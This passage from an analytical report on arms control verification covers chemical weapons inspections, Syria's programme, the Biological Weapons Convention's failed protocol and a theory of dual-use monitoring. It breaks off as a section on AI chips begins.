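No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council could block one, but the embarrassment of being wrong is probably a bigger deterrent. In 1993, after the convention had opened for signature, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying thiodiglycol and another precursor to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors in Saudi Arabia opened its containers and found neither chemical. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials recalled the incident for years. A government that requests a challenge inspection also risks facing one in return. The procedure has worked in practice inspections held by Britain and others, but nobody knows whether a hostile government would admit the inspectors.

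### The plants inspectors are least likely to see

Some factories make a single product continuously for years in equipment built for it. Others, common in the pharmaceutical and speciality chemicals industries, make small batches of many products and can switch between them within days. These multipurpose plants would be the most useful to a weapons programme. Critics such as the American arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker have argued that they get too little attention under the inspection system.

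The inspection thresholds are part of the problem. A contract manufacturer that makes nine tonnes each of 20 different compounds produces 180 tonnes a year and is exempt from inspection. A fertiliser factory that makes half a million tonnes of urea can be inspected, although its equipment would be almost useless for making nerve gas.

The declarations also contain little detail. For these plants, a company reports its address, broad product codes, the approximate number of plants and a production range. UKNA tells firms that inspectors arrive with little, if any, knowledge of the manufacturing processes, because companies do not declare them. The software that selects sites for inspection therefore has little data to work with.

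The OPCW largely accepted the criticism. Rogelio Pfirter, its director-general in the 2000s, told member states that some of these facilities were highly relevant to the convention. From 2008, the OPCW changed its selection method to favour sites with more worrying characteristics. It also asked governments to declare more about each plant. Many developing countries resisted, arguing that the convention puts listed chemicals first and that extra inspections would fall on their own growing industries.

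Even with good selection, coverage is sparse. More than 4,000 of these sites are liable to inspection. If the OPCW chose 130 a year at random, each would have about a 3 per cent chance of inspection in any year, or 15 per cent over five years. That might worry a company director who risks prison, but a government that has decided to cheat could reasonably take the risk. It could also use a plant below the declaration threshold. Lower thresholds would cover more of the flexible plants, but they would also open hundreds of small firms to inspection, and those firms' main asset is their processes. The negotiators chose thresholds that industry would accept, which left this gap.

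### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations removed. Most of the agents were destroyed abroad. In January 2016 the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed.

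The OPCW could never verify that Syria's declaration was complete. Inspectors identified 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions, and by March 2026 they had closed only seven. Meanwhile, Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member.

A 2013 decision of the Executive Council allowed inspectors in Syria to visit any site that another government linked to the weapons programme, which in practice gave them much of the access that a challenge inspection would have provided. But Syrian officials chose which documents and witnesses the inspectors saw. Routine industrial inspections would not have helped much, because the programme belonged to a state military research centre.

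Access improved only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, when the new authorities asked for help and experts from the old programme began to talk. The OPCW now thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved. Its teams visited 20 of them in the year to March 2026 and collected 19 samples. At that pace, visiting the rest would take at least four more years. Syrian officials also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents in January 2026.

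Cooperation has not prevented mistakes. In January 2026 inspectors travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked the Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders where they were. On arrival they learned that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and that workers had reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Syria promised an investigation.

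Destruction has since begun. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026. Syria's envoy to the United Nations called the work the first destruction of chemical materials on Syrian soil in over a decade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the state news agency, reports that Syria announced in November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. The Executive Council had already adopted a decision in July, co-sponsored by 66 states, on restoring Syria's rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision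 by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

### Chlorine

Many of the Syrian attacks used chlorine, which the inspection system does not cover. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and because it contains no carbon, the plants that make it do not count as other chemical production facilities either. Companies can make and sell it without reporting to the OPCW.

Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules because it is produced on such a large scale. The world makes about 90 million tonnes a year for plastics, medicines and clean water, so a missing one-tonne cylinder would go unnoticed. Widely used chemicals can still be listed, as phosgene is in Schedule 3 even though firms make it by the million tonnes. But listing chlorine there would not have stopped the Syrian air force from using it, because Schedule 3 inspections check producers above 200 tonnes a year and the air force needed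 only cylinders from a waterworks or a chemical supplier.

The general purpose criterion still applies, so the cylinder becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier loads it into a helicopter for use in an attack. Enforcement has to come afterwards, through investigation. In January 2026 the OPCW's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, striking a cave system in a valley and injuring 35 people. An earlier OPCW mission had identified the weapon as an industrial chlorine cylinder. The report came more than nine years after the attack and more than a year after the government responsible had fallen.

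### Export licences and the Australia Group

Iraq bought much of the thiodiglycol for its mustard gas abroad. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, shipped Iraq more than a thousand tonnes, and a Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. In the 1980s individual governments responded to Iraq's purchases with export controls, but their lists of controlled chemicals differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another.

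In 1985 Australia brought the exporters together to agree on a common list of controlled exports. The Australia Group now has more than 40 members, including the European Union. Like the suppliers of missile technology, it has no treaty or inspectors. Members require export licences for several dozen precursors, the first listed being thiodiglycol, and for equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors, pumps and valves. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving an essentially identical one.

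Members of the Australia Group apply their export controls to countries whether or not they have joined the convention. Iran, a member of the convention since 1997 and a victim of Iraqi gas attacks, has complained that this is unlawful. Article XI protects trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes and bars parties from keeping restrictions that conflict with their obligations. Iran, China and others have argued that a country which accepts inspection should be able to buy what it needs, without a private group judging it a second time. India made similar complaints before it joined the group in 2018.

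The group's members reply that Article I also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they cannot meet that duty without knowing where their exports go. They also say they refuse very few export licences.

The charge of duplication is partly right. For thiodiglycol, the convention already bans sales to non-members and requires both exporter and importer to declare larger shipments, so the licence adds an advance check on shipments that the OPCW will learn about later. But OPCW declarations do not cover pumps, reactors or unscheduled precursors. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because the countries that write the list are mostly rich exporters, unlike most of those that have to apply under it. Syria's record also supports the members' case for caution, since the country was a party to the convention for eleven years while hiding part of its programme.

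The group's list also includes disease organisms and the equipment for growing them. Its licences for these duplicate much less, because governments tried and failed to add inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons.

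## Biotechnology and the treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is an early form of the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaccine factories, antibiotic plants, laboratories that study anthrax and military research on defence against germ weapons all remain lawful. Article X gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful work.

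The convention has no lists of organisms, limits on quantity or inspectors. Such limits would be hard to set because germs multiply. Thirty doublings turn a milligram of bacteria into about a tonne, and many bacteria double in less than an hour, so a factory with large fermenters could do this in days. The accounting the IAEA uses for plutonium would not work, because a laboratory could divert a few drops of a culture and replace them overnight.

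### Why the drafters did without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the Soviet Union and many neutral states objected because earlier agreements had treated the two together. Opinion shifted after November 1969, when President Nixon gave up American biological weapons and ordered the stocks destroyed. American officials thought the weapons were unpredictable in battle and added little to the nuclear arsenal.

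The British plan provided for international investigation of suspected violations. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to a separate treaty on condition that it omit such investigations, and the United States and Britain accepted. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. France abstained when the General Assembly voted on the text, partly because it found the controls inadequate, and then banned biological weapons under its own law.

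Accepting a treaty without inspections was reasonable given what Washington believed at the time. The United States had already given up its biological weapons unilaterally, so it lost nothing by signing, and it expected to lose little if others cheated. Few experts thought inspections would work anyway, because so many ordinary factories could produce biological weapons.

### Biopreparat

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and antibiotics but also developed biological weapons for the army. Its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat.

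The West had a warning in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and no other government had the right to inspect the site. The United States and Britain gathered more intelligence during the 1980s, but *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) credits the breakthrough to a defector. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in late 1989. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the information, and he agreed to let a joint team see some of the sites. Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed.

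The team visited four institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that gave the staff time to clean up and rehearse. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors recognised these stories as false largely because Pasechnik had told them what to expect.

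### Al Hakam

When Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad in 1988, it had signed the convention but not ratified it. The plant made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War. The 1991 ceasefire obliged Iraq to ratify the convention and to admit the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors could go anywhere. Managers told them that the plant grew microbes as protein for animal feed, and it did later produce some feed and a biological pesticide. The inspectors found its fences and isolation odd but had no proof that it had another purpose.

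The proof came from import records. In 1988 Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories culture bacteria, supposedly for hospital tests. Its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries, though the medium keeps for only a few years. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making the agents but denied putting them into weapons. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

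In Iraq, import records forced a partial confession before a defector spoke, though it took inspectors with almost unlimited powers four years to get it. Kelly, who also inspected there, writes that both Iraq and the Soviet Union denied everything until a defector spoke, but this is true only of the Soviet Union.

### The exchange of visits

Gorbachev's invitation at first covered only Soviet sites, but Soviet officials soon asked to see Western sites in return. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had broken the convention. The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2019) describes this as the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating a post-war arms control treaty. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site, normally at 24 hours' notice and subject to the protection of trade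 secrets.

| Date | Visitors | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | four Biopreparat institutes | evidence of weapons research, and false explanations |
| December 1991 | Soviet | three current or former American weapons sites and a vaccine contractor | remains of the programme that ended in 1969 |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk | signs of large-scale production after 1975 at the first three |
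| February and March 1994 | Russian | two Pfizer sites, an American animal disease laboratory and Evans Medical in Liverpool | no sign of a current weapons programme |

The Pfizer site at Vigo, Indiana, had been a wartime germ weapons plant, and the Russian visitors found its derelict remains. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets there and at Groton, Connecticut, that it allowed the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to harm Pfizer's business. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. British officials helped the company prepare for its visit, and it answered the Russian requests without difficulty.

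In Russia, the visitors' main problem was how site boundaries were defined. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their locations with other organisations of concern, but Russian officials defined each site by its legal ownership and would open neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. New rules in 1994 limited visits to two days. Managed access did not help, because it depends on a host who wants to convince the visitors, and each refusal made the visitors more suspicious.

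Russia also kept its military biological sites closed, and Kelly believed Biopreparat was only the periphery of the programme. The United States and Britain were pursuing other matters with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The last step in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the United States never answered.

### The draft protocol

While the visits were going on, other governments were trying to add inspections to the convention itself. A group of government experts, known as VEREX, listed 21 possible measures and reported in September 1993 that some of them would strengthen the treaty. Nobody has examined the technical side thoroughly since, according to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the Geneva meetings. In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for "a legally binding instrument" (BWC Implementation Support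 Unit, 2023). By the spring of 2001 the group had a disputed text of 343 pages, which its chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced with a 218-page compromise.

Under Tóth's text, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide. Most would have been "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites, with two weeks' notice, up to four inspectors and a two-day limit. The host would have decided how much the inspectors saw. Inspectors could also have visited to clear up a doubtful declaration if the host agreed. A party that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation of a particular facility, which would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's council.

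### Would inspections reveal too much?

American drug companies objected mainly to the random visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, would accept investigations of a specific suspicion if a strong majority of governments approved each one. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, and a few stolen cells are enough to copy it. Kelly reports that Pfizer's anger over the Russian visits spread through the industry and contributed to the American rejection of the protocol.

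Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, made a related argument to the Ad Hoc Group on 25 July 2001 in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that production capacity reveals the size of a firm's market, and that a firm may owe its efficiency to an ordinary arrangement of equipment. Inspectors could work out both even if the firm covered up a good deal, and doing so would make it look guilty. Rivals could also use the procedures to spread false allegations. The United States also worried, on military grounds, that the draft would expose too much of its biodefence programme, which was the largest declared.

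Defenders replied that the host controlled access on routine visits, so a firm could keep inspectors away from its strains. They could also point to trial visits. Britain held several practice inspections in the 1990s, some at commercial plants, and concluded that firms could satisfy inspectors without giving up secrets. Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint trial at a large vaccine factory. The inspectors in these trials came from friendly governments, so the trials could not show what inspectors from a hostile one might learn. The Russian visits to Pfizer and Evans Medical were a harder test, and Kelly records no lost secret from either. European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept the text.

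### Would inspections detect too little?

Mahley's other objection, that inspections would reveal too little, would have applied even if companies had no secrets. Making a chemical weapons precursor requires recognisable equipment, and for economic reasons only a limited number of plants do it. But almost any biological facility of some size could be converted to weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant facilities in the United States alone at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would choose from the small sample of these that had been declared, and most visits would be to countries with little reason to cheat. Mahley said the US government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

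An American experiment gave some support to the idea that a small germ plant could be built unnoticed. In 1999 and 2000 the Pentagon bought equipment on the open market and secretly built a small working plant in Nevada, using harmless bacteria, to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do the same. Traces of germ production are also easy to remove. Uranium particles revealed Iran's nuclear work even after it had refurbished a workshop, but a drug plant routinely sterilises its equipment between batches.

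The protocol's supporters wanted random visits to make a government less sure that it could keep a secret, and never expected them to catch a weapon on the production line. The government would have to keep its false story about a declared plant consistent year after year, and an undeclared plant would itself be a violation if anyone found it. Investigations would also let governments act on intelligence, which they had been unable to do after Sverdlovsk. James Leonard, who had helped negotiate the original convention for the United States, told Congress that the protocol would improve American security despite its clear imperfections, according to a summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

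The evidence supports Mahley on random visits. Inspectors in Russia relied on defectors, and UNSCOM spent years at Al Hakam with far greater powers than the protocol offered. On investigations, the evidence supports the protocol's supporters. Access helped outsiders confirm good information once they had it, and in Iraq the demand for accounts led to an admission. Mahley dismissed the whole package without considering visits and investigations separately.

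Mahley's two objections, that a visit would be too shallow to find a weapon and that it could expose a trade secret, can both be true. A competitor can learn a good deal from a fermenter's size and layout, but they don't show what grew in it last month. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring a cheat may require more monitoring than a drug company or a biodefence laboratory will accept. Leaving access to the host's discretion protected secrets but weakened the visits.

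### Collapse

Mahley announced that the United States would not support the text even with changes, and the negotiations collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Washington's doubts were well known, but Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (2002) that few governments had expected it to reject the negotiating format as well. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states were willing to work from Tóth's text.

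Some American critics thought the talks would have failed anyway, because other governments were using them to attack export controls. Mahley quoted demands from other governments to dissolve separate export control groups and to remove every mention of confidential business information. Such demands could have caused a deadlock later, but the American refusal came before anyone had to compromise on them.

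Six weeks after the speech, The New York Times reported on the Nevada plant and other secret American biodefence work. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said the United States had left the work out of its annual voluntary reports under the convention. The work may have been lawful, but other governments had no way to check. At the review conference that December, less than two hours before closing time, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and the parties then settled for annual meetings that could discuss the convention but not negotiate changes to it.

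### The working group since 2022

The parties put verification back on the agenda in December 2022, when a review conference created a working group open to all of them. The group covers seven subjects, from scientific advice to compliance, and decides by consensus. The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), delegates had agreed on only about half of the draft report.

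Delegates moved faster in 2026. By the end of August they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to a secretariat estimate reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The rest included some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes continuing disagreement over export restrictions, which some importing countries see as a breach of Article X. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in relation to verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The previous November, China had called for a legally binding protocol with verification.

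Agreement on the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would not bring inspections. The draft recommends another working group, which would develop verification measures and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. It also encourages governments to hold trial visits with industry, as Britain did thirty years ago. The convention's permanent secretariat would grow from four people to seven.

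The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining text. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned them in August that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding".

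## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, governments tried to restrain a weapon while keeping the industry that shared its technology.

| Case | Banned | Allowed | Counted or observed | Protection for secrets | How cheating occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German aircraft, 1920–26 | an air force; aircraft above set limits | smaller and slower civil aircraft | aircraft, engines, factories, designs | none | hidden engines, foreign registration, a secret school in Russia |
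| Nuclear power | nuclear explosives | reactors, enrichment, reprocessing | uranium and plutonium, by weight | agreed strategic points | undeclared plants in Iraq and Iran |
| Civil nuclear explosions | single blasts above 150 kilotons | smaller blasts for engineering | yield | no view inside the canister; duplicate instruments | none established |
| Missiles and space rockets | launchers above a ceiling; most exports of large missiles | satellite launches | silos, launchers, export licences | sealed containers and guarded areas | companies' advice to China on failing rockets |
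| Satellites | nuclear weapons in orbit | almost everything else | orbits, from the ground | no inspections | no ban on anti-satellite weapons to break |
| Chemicals | toxic chemicals held as weapons | the same chemicals for industry | tonnages and plants | managed access; restricted instruments | undeclared stocks and chlorine attacks in Syria |
| Biotechnology | germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | vaccines, drugs, defensive research | nothing routinely | no inspections | Soviet and Iraqi weapons work behind civilian fronts |

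Inspectors did best where they could measure quantities, such as the weight of plutonium or the amount of thiodiglycol on a factory's sales invoices. Nobody found an equivalent measure for bacterial cultures or for spacecraft that can dock with other spacecraft.

### Two properties and four predictions

Vaynman and Volpe trace such differences to the technology. They argue that how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones determines how much monitoring an agreement needs, and that how deeply the technology is integrated into the military and the civilian economy determines how much monitoring governments can accept.

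Distinguishability depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long conversion takes. Integration depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Each property is high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Military and civilian versions | Uses | Prediction | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Support, as coded |
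|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | few | best prospects | 2 | 2 | 2 strong |
| Hard to tell apart | few | agreements with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 6 | 3 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Easy to tell apart | many | agreements checked by intelligence or restricted inspections | 16 | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Hard to tell apart | many | a "dead zone" with almost no agreements | 5 | 1 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

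The test covers 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from artillery to lasers. Five changed category over time and count twice, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe graded the two properties, then read the negotiating record to see whether concerns about detection or disclosure had narrowed the options. They left out components such as vacuum pumps and general technologies such as electricity. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and appeared to confirm the theory, even though governments had little reason to limit them.

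Nuclear power fits well. An American official wrote in 1967 that states could often locate a nuclear plant unaided, but that finding out what went on inside usually required inspection. Inspectors at a reactor also learn little about the host's army. West German officials complained that year that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but raised no wider military risk. They even thought inspection would help them by showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb, which would reduce its incentive to attack.

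Chemicals have many uses in the economy, but chemical weapons belong to a few specialised military units, so Vaynman and Volpe grade the technology's integration into the economy and the military separately. They group chemicals with nuclear power because they assume that governments worry most about military secrets. Chemical companies had secrets too, but the industry was old and regulators in many countries already inspected it.

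Vaynman and Volpe give biotechnology after 1953 the same grades as chemicals, yet they place it in the dead zone. They explain that drug companies were still making discoveries worth hiding, so commercial secrecy outweighed the military's relative lack of concern. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the grades alone. They also had to look at how hard each industry resisted inspection, which is part of what the theory was supposed to predict.

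The dates are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1971, and Vaynman and Volpe trace the great expansion of commercial biotechnology to genetic engineering in 1973. Under the theory, a treaty should have been nearly impossible if the technology was already widely integrated by 1968, and governments should have been able to accept inspections if it still had few uses. Instead, they signed a broad ban without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to American misjudgment of Soviet intentions, and suggest that no treaty might have been better than one so easy to violate.

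### How far to trust the test

Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies knowing how the negotiations had ended. They published their criteria and case histories, so other scholars can check the grades and could reach different ones. The outcome for both motor vehicles and hypersonic missiles is "no agreements", but Vaynman and Volpe count the vehicles as strong support and the missiles as neutral because, in their view, other factors made limits on the missiles unattractive. Other factors may also have made limits on lorries unattractive.

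Some of the theory's predictions are vague enough to fit opposite results. Under the theory, states should tolerate inspections of a technology with few uses, such as the long-range rocket of the early 1960s. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in 1964, yet the episode still counts as strong support for the theory because detection was the obstacle to agreement.

Military and civilian aircraft are graded as easy to tell apart for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. That grade suits a modern fighter, but in 1919 the Allies' adviser thought a Gotha without bomb racks could be made into a bomber with a day's work. If German aircraft were graded as hard to tell apart, they would fall in the dead zone, and the only explanation for the Allies' inspectors would be that Germany could not refuse them.

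Vaynman and Volpe accept that defeated states are a special case, and their other evidence from Versailles supports the same conclusion. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Inspectors were supposed to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, which proved difficult, and Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep making unannounced visits.

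The count of agreements also overstates the support for the theory. Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare, yet 22 of the 29 episodes include an agreement. An episode is counted this way even if it produced only one narrow treaty in a century. The agreements on conventional explosives, for example, mostly concern mines and booby traps and leave nearly all other explosives unrestricted.

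Even so, the dead zone has one agreement in five episodes, compared with 21 in 24 elsewhere. If the 22 agreements had fallen at random among the 29 episodes, the dead zone would have had at most one about once in 150 tries. Moving chemicals into the dead zone, to match biotechnology, raises the chance of such a lopsided result to about one in 55. These odds overstate the evidence because the episodes are not independent. For example, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited aircraft, helicopters and armoured vehicles together. The pattern is probably real, but a simpler cause might explain part of it, since governments may not want to limit a technology that is useful everywhere.

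Technologies can also change category. Of the five that did, biotechnology, drones and satellites ended in the dead zone, partly because civilian use spread. An agreement that permits commercial use therefore allows growth that can later make compliance harder to check. Rockets moved the other way once armies put their missiles in silos, a military decision that could have gone differently. Treaties can reinforce the difference between civilian and military rockets, as START did by keeping space launch sites at least 100 km from missile bases.

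### Did the great powers simply want these agreements?

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), an earlier paper that Vaynman co-wrote with Coe, gives a rival explanation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty based on power. It argues that most governments gave up the bomb willingly because they preferred a world in which few states had it. A few wanted it anyway, and the United States and the Soviet Union acted together to coerce them. On this account, neither would have restrained its own allies while the other armed its friends, and the two could enforce the treaty only because there were few states to coerce.

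The timing supports this. The same materials could already fuel both reactors and bombs in the 1950s, but the superpowers did not push for a treaty until well into the 1960s. Coe and Vaynman argue that each superpower saw advantages in letting chosen allies have nuclear weapons until France and China showed how hard it could be to control an ally that had acquired them.

Historians disagree about the motive. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that Moscow's main fear was a West German bomb, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. The Soviet Union did not criticise India when it tested its device in 1974. Another reviewer,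 Hal Brands, quotes President Carter's defence secretary as saying of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". This selective enforcement weakens the claim that the superpowers consistently opposed proliferation and supports the broader claim that their interests decided which rules were enforced.

The non-proliferation regime outlived the Soviet Union, so collusion between the two superpowers cannot fully explain it. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War strengthened American non-proliferation policy, because hold-outs could no longer play one superpower off against the other. Bell et al. (2023) credit American military and economic power, as well as American strength in the civilian nuclear industry. The role of the nuclear industry fits the case of Taiwan, where control of reactor fuel gave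 Washington leverage over the government.

Vaynman and Volpe reply that shared interest does not explain why states accepted inspections. The superpowers could press others to sign, but the bargain held because inspectors at a reactor put few military secrets at risk. Their best evidence is the anti-satellite weapons talks of the late 1970s, when both superpowers wanted limits but could not find a way to verify compliance.

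The technological account explains the chemical weapons case less well. Western governments had insisted on mandatory inspections since the talks began in 1980, but the Soviet Union accepted them only in 1987. By then its leadership had changed, while chemical plants were much the same. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic politics is central and that leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that expected deception from a rival may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, which fairly describes the West's dealings with Gorbachev.

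The evidence suggests that political interest determines whether states reach an agreement and whom they force to obey it, while the technology has more influence on how compliance is checked. Neither explains very well why the United States refused biological weapons inspections in 2001, since European governments with large drug industries accepted them.

### Where the cheating happened

Governments that cheated generally avoided the commercial sites that inspectors visited. Iraq enriched uranium in buildings that inspectors did not enter, and Iran did so in an undeclared workshop. Syria's weapons belonged to a military research centre outside the routine inspection of industry. In biology, which had no inspections, the Soviet Union and Iraq used ostensibly civilian organisations as cover. Routine inspection seems to have pushed cheating away from declared industry. This is useful because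 a government that has to build a second, secret plant spends more and risks exposure.

The German aircraft makers are the exception, because they hid engines and filed misleading designs at factories the Allies knew well. The inspectors could go anywhere in Germany, so a secret factory was not much safer than a declared one, and the army sent its most incriminating work to Russia.

This comparison includes only discovered cheating, so it would leave out a government that diverted material from a declared plant and was never caught. In 1990 Iraq planned to take the fuel from its inspected reactors, so the declared sites were not safe from a government that wanted material quickly.

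Secret programs usually came to light because someone reported them. An opposition group revealed Natanz, and a defector revealed Biopreparat. Inspectors then gathered the evidence that made these accusations credible to other governments.

Civilian cover may also help a government stop cheating. The Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) presents Reid Pauly's argument that a government caught with dual-use equipment can return to compliance while denying that it ever broke the rules, and so avoid humiliation at home. Iran accepted tight limits in 2015 while insisting that its programme had always been peaceful. But a denial leaves the past unexplained, so other governments may stay suspicious, as the United States did of Iraq.

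### When industry helped and when it resisted

Chemical firms supported inspection, the West German nuclear industry came to accept it, and American drug companies fought it. The German aircraft makers of the 1920s had no say in the rules and evaded them.

Firms' cooperation with inspections depended partly on how much a visitor could steal. A drug company had more to lose than a chemical plant that used established processes. Nuclear firms also had designs worth stealing, but they became more cooperative after the rules limited inspectors to agreed points.

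Firms also cared whether their competitors faced the same burden. West German reactor makers objected to inspections that their American and British rivals did not face. The Chemical Weapons Convention applied to every member and restricted trade with non-members, so American firms had more to fear if the United States stayed out than if it joined. The Allies limited German airliners but not their own, and German manufacturers treated the limits as an attack on their business.

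The biological protocol would have covered the drug companies' foreign competitors too, but this equal treatment was not enough to win the companies' support. The chemical makers had been able to try out inspections and help write the procedures before their government had to decide on the chemical treaty, while the American drug industry's best-known experience of inspection was the unwelcome Russian visit to Pfizer.

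### What commerce did to breakout time

In most of the cases, permitted commercial use shortened the time a country would need to build a banned weapon or force, but by very different amounts. German airlines kept factories and pilots ready for an air force, which still needed years of building and training. India's satellite launcher supplied the first-stage motor for a missile. A large vaccine plant could grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in days, although turning the bacteria into a working weapon would take longer.

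Nuclear power varies most in how close commercial use brings a country to a bomb. A reactor that burns imported fuel gives a government trained engineers but no easy route to bomb material, and it provides electricity that the government could lose if it pursued a weapon. An enrichment plant can cut the time needed to make bomb material to weeks. Miller's finding that power programmes rarely lead to bombs therefore offers little reassurance about countries that enrich their own fuel.

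Governments could lengthen breakout time by capping the civilian industry's capabilities, but a cap lasted only if customers had another supplier. Iran could buy reactor fuel from Russia, whereas German airlines had to evade the limits to get the aircraft they wanted. A cap on fermenters low enough to lengthen breakout time would close most vaccine plants.

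## AI chips and data centres

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. They use the same chips for inference, running finished models for users. Most proposals for an international agreement on AI would control compute, the computing power that these chips supply, while letting at least part of the industry continue operating.

### How far chips resemble uranium

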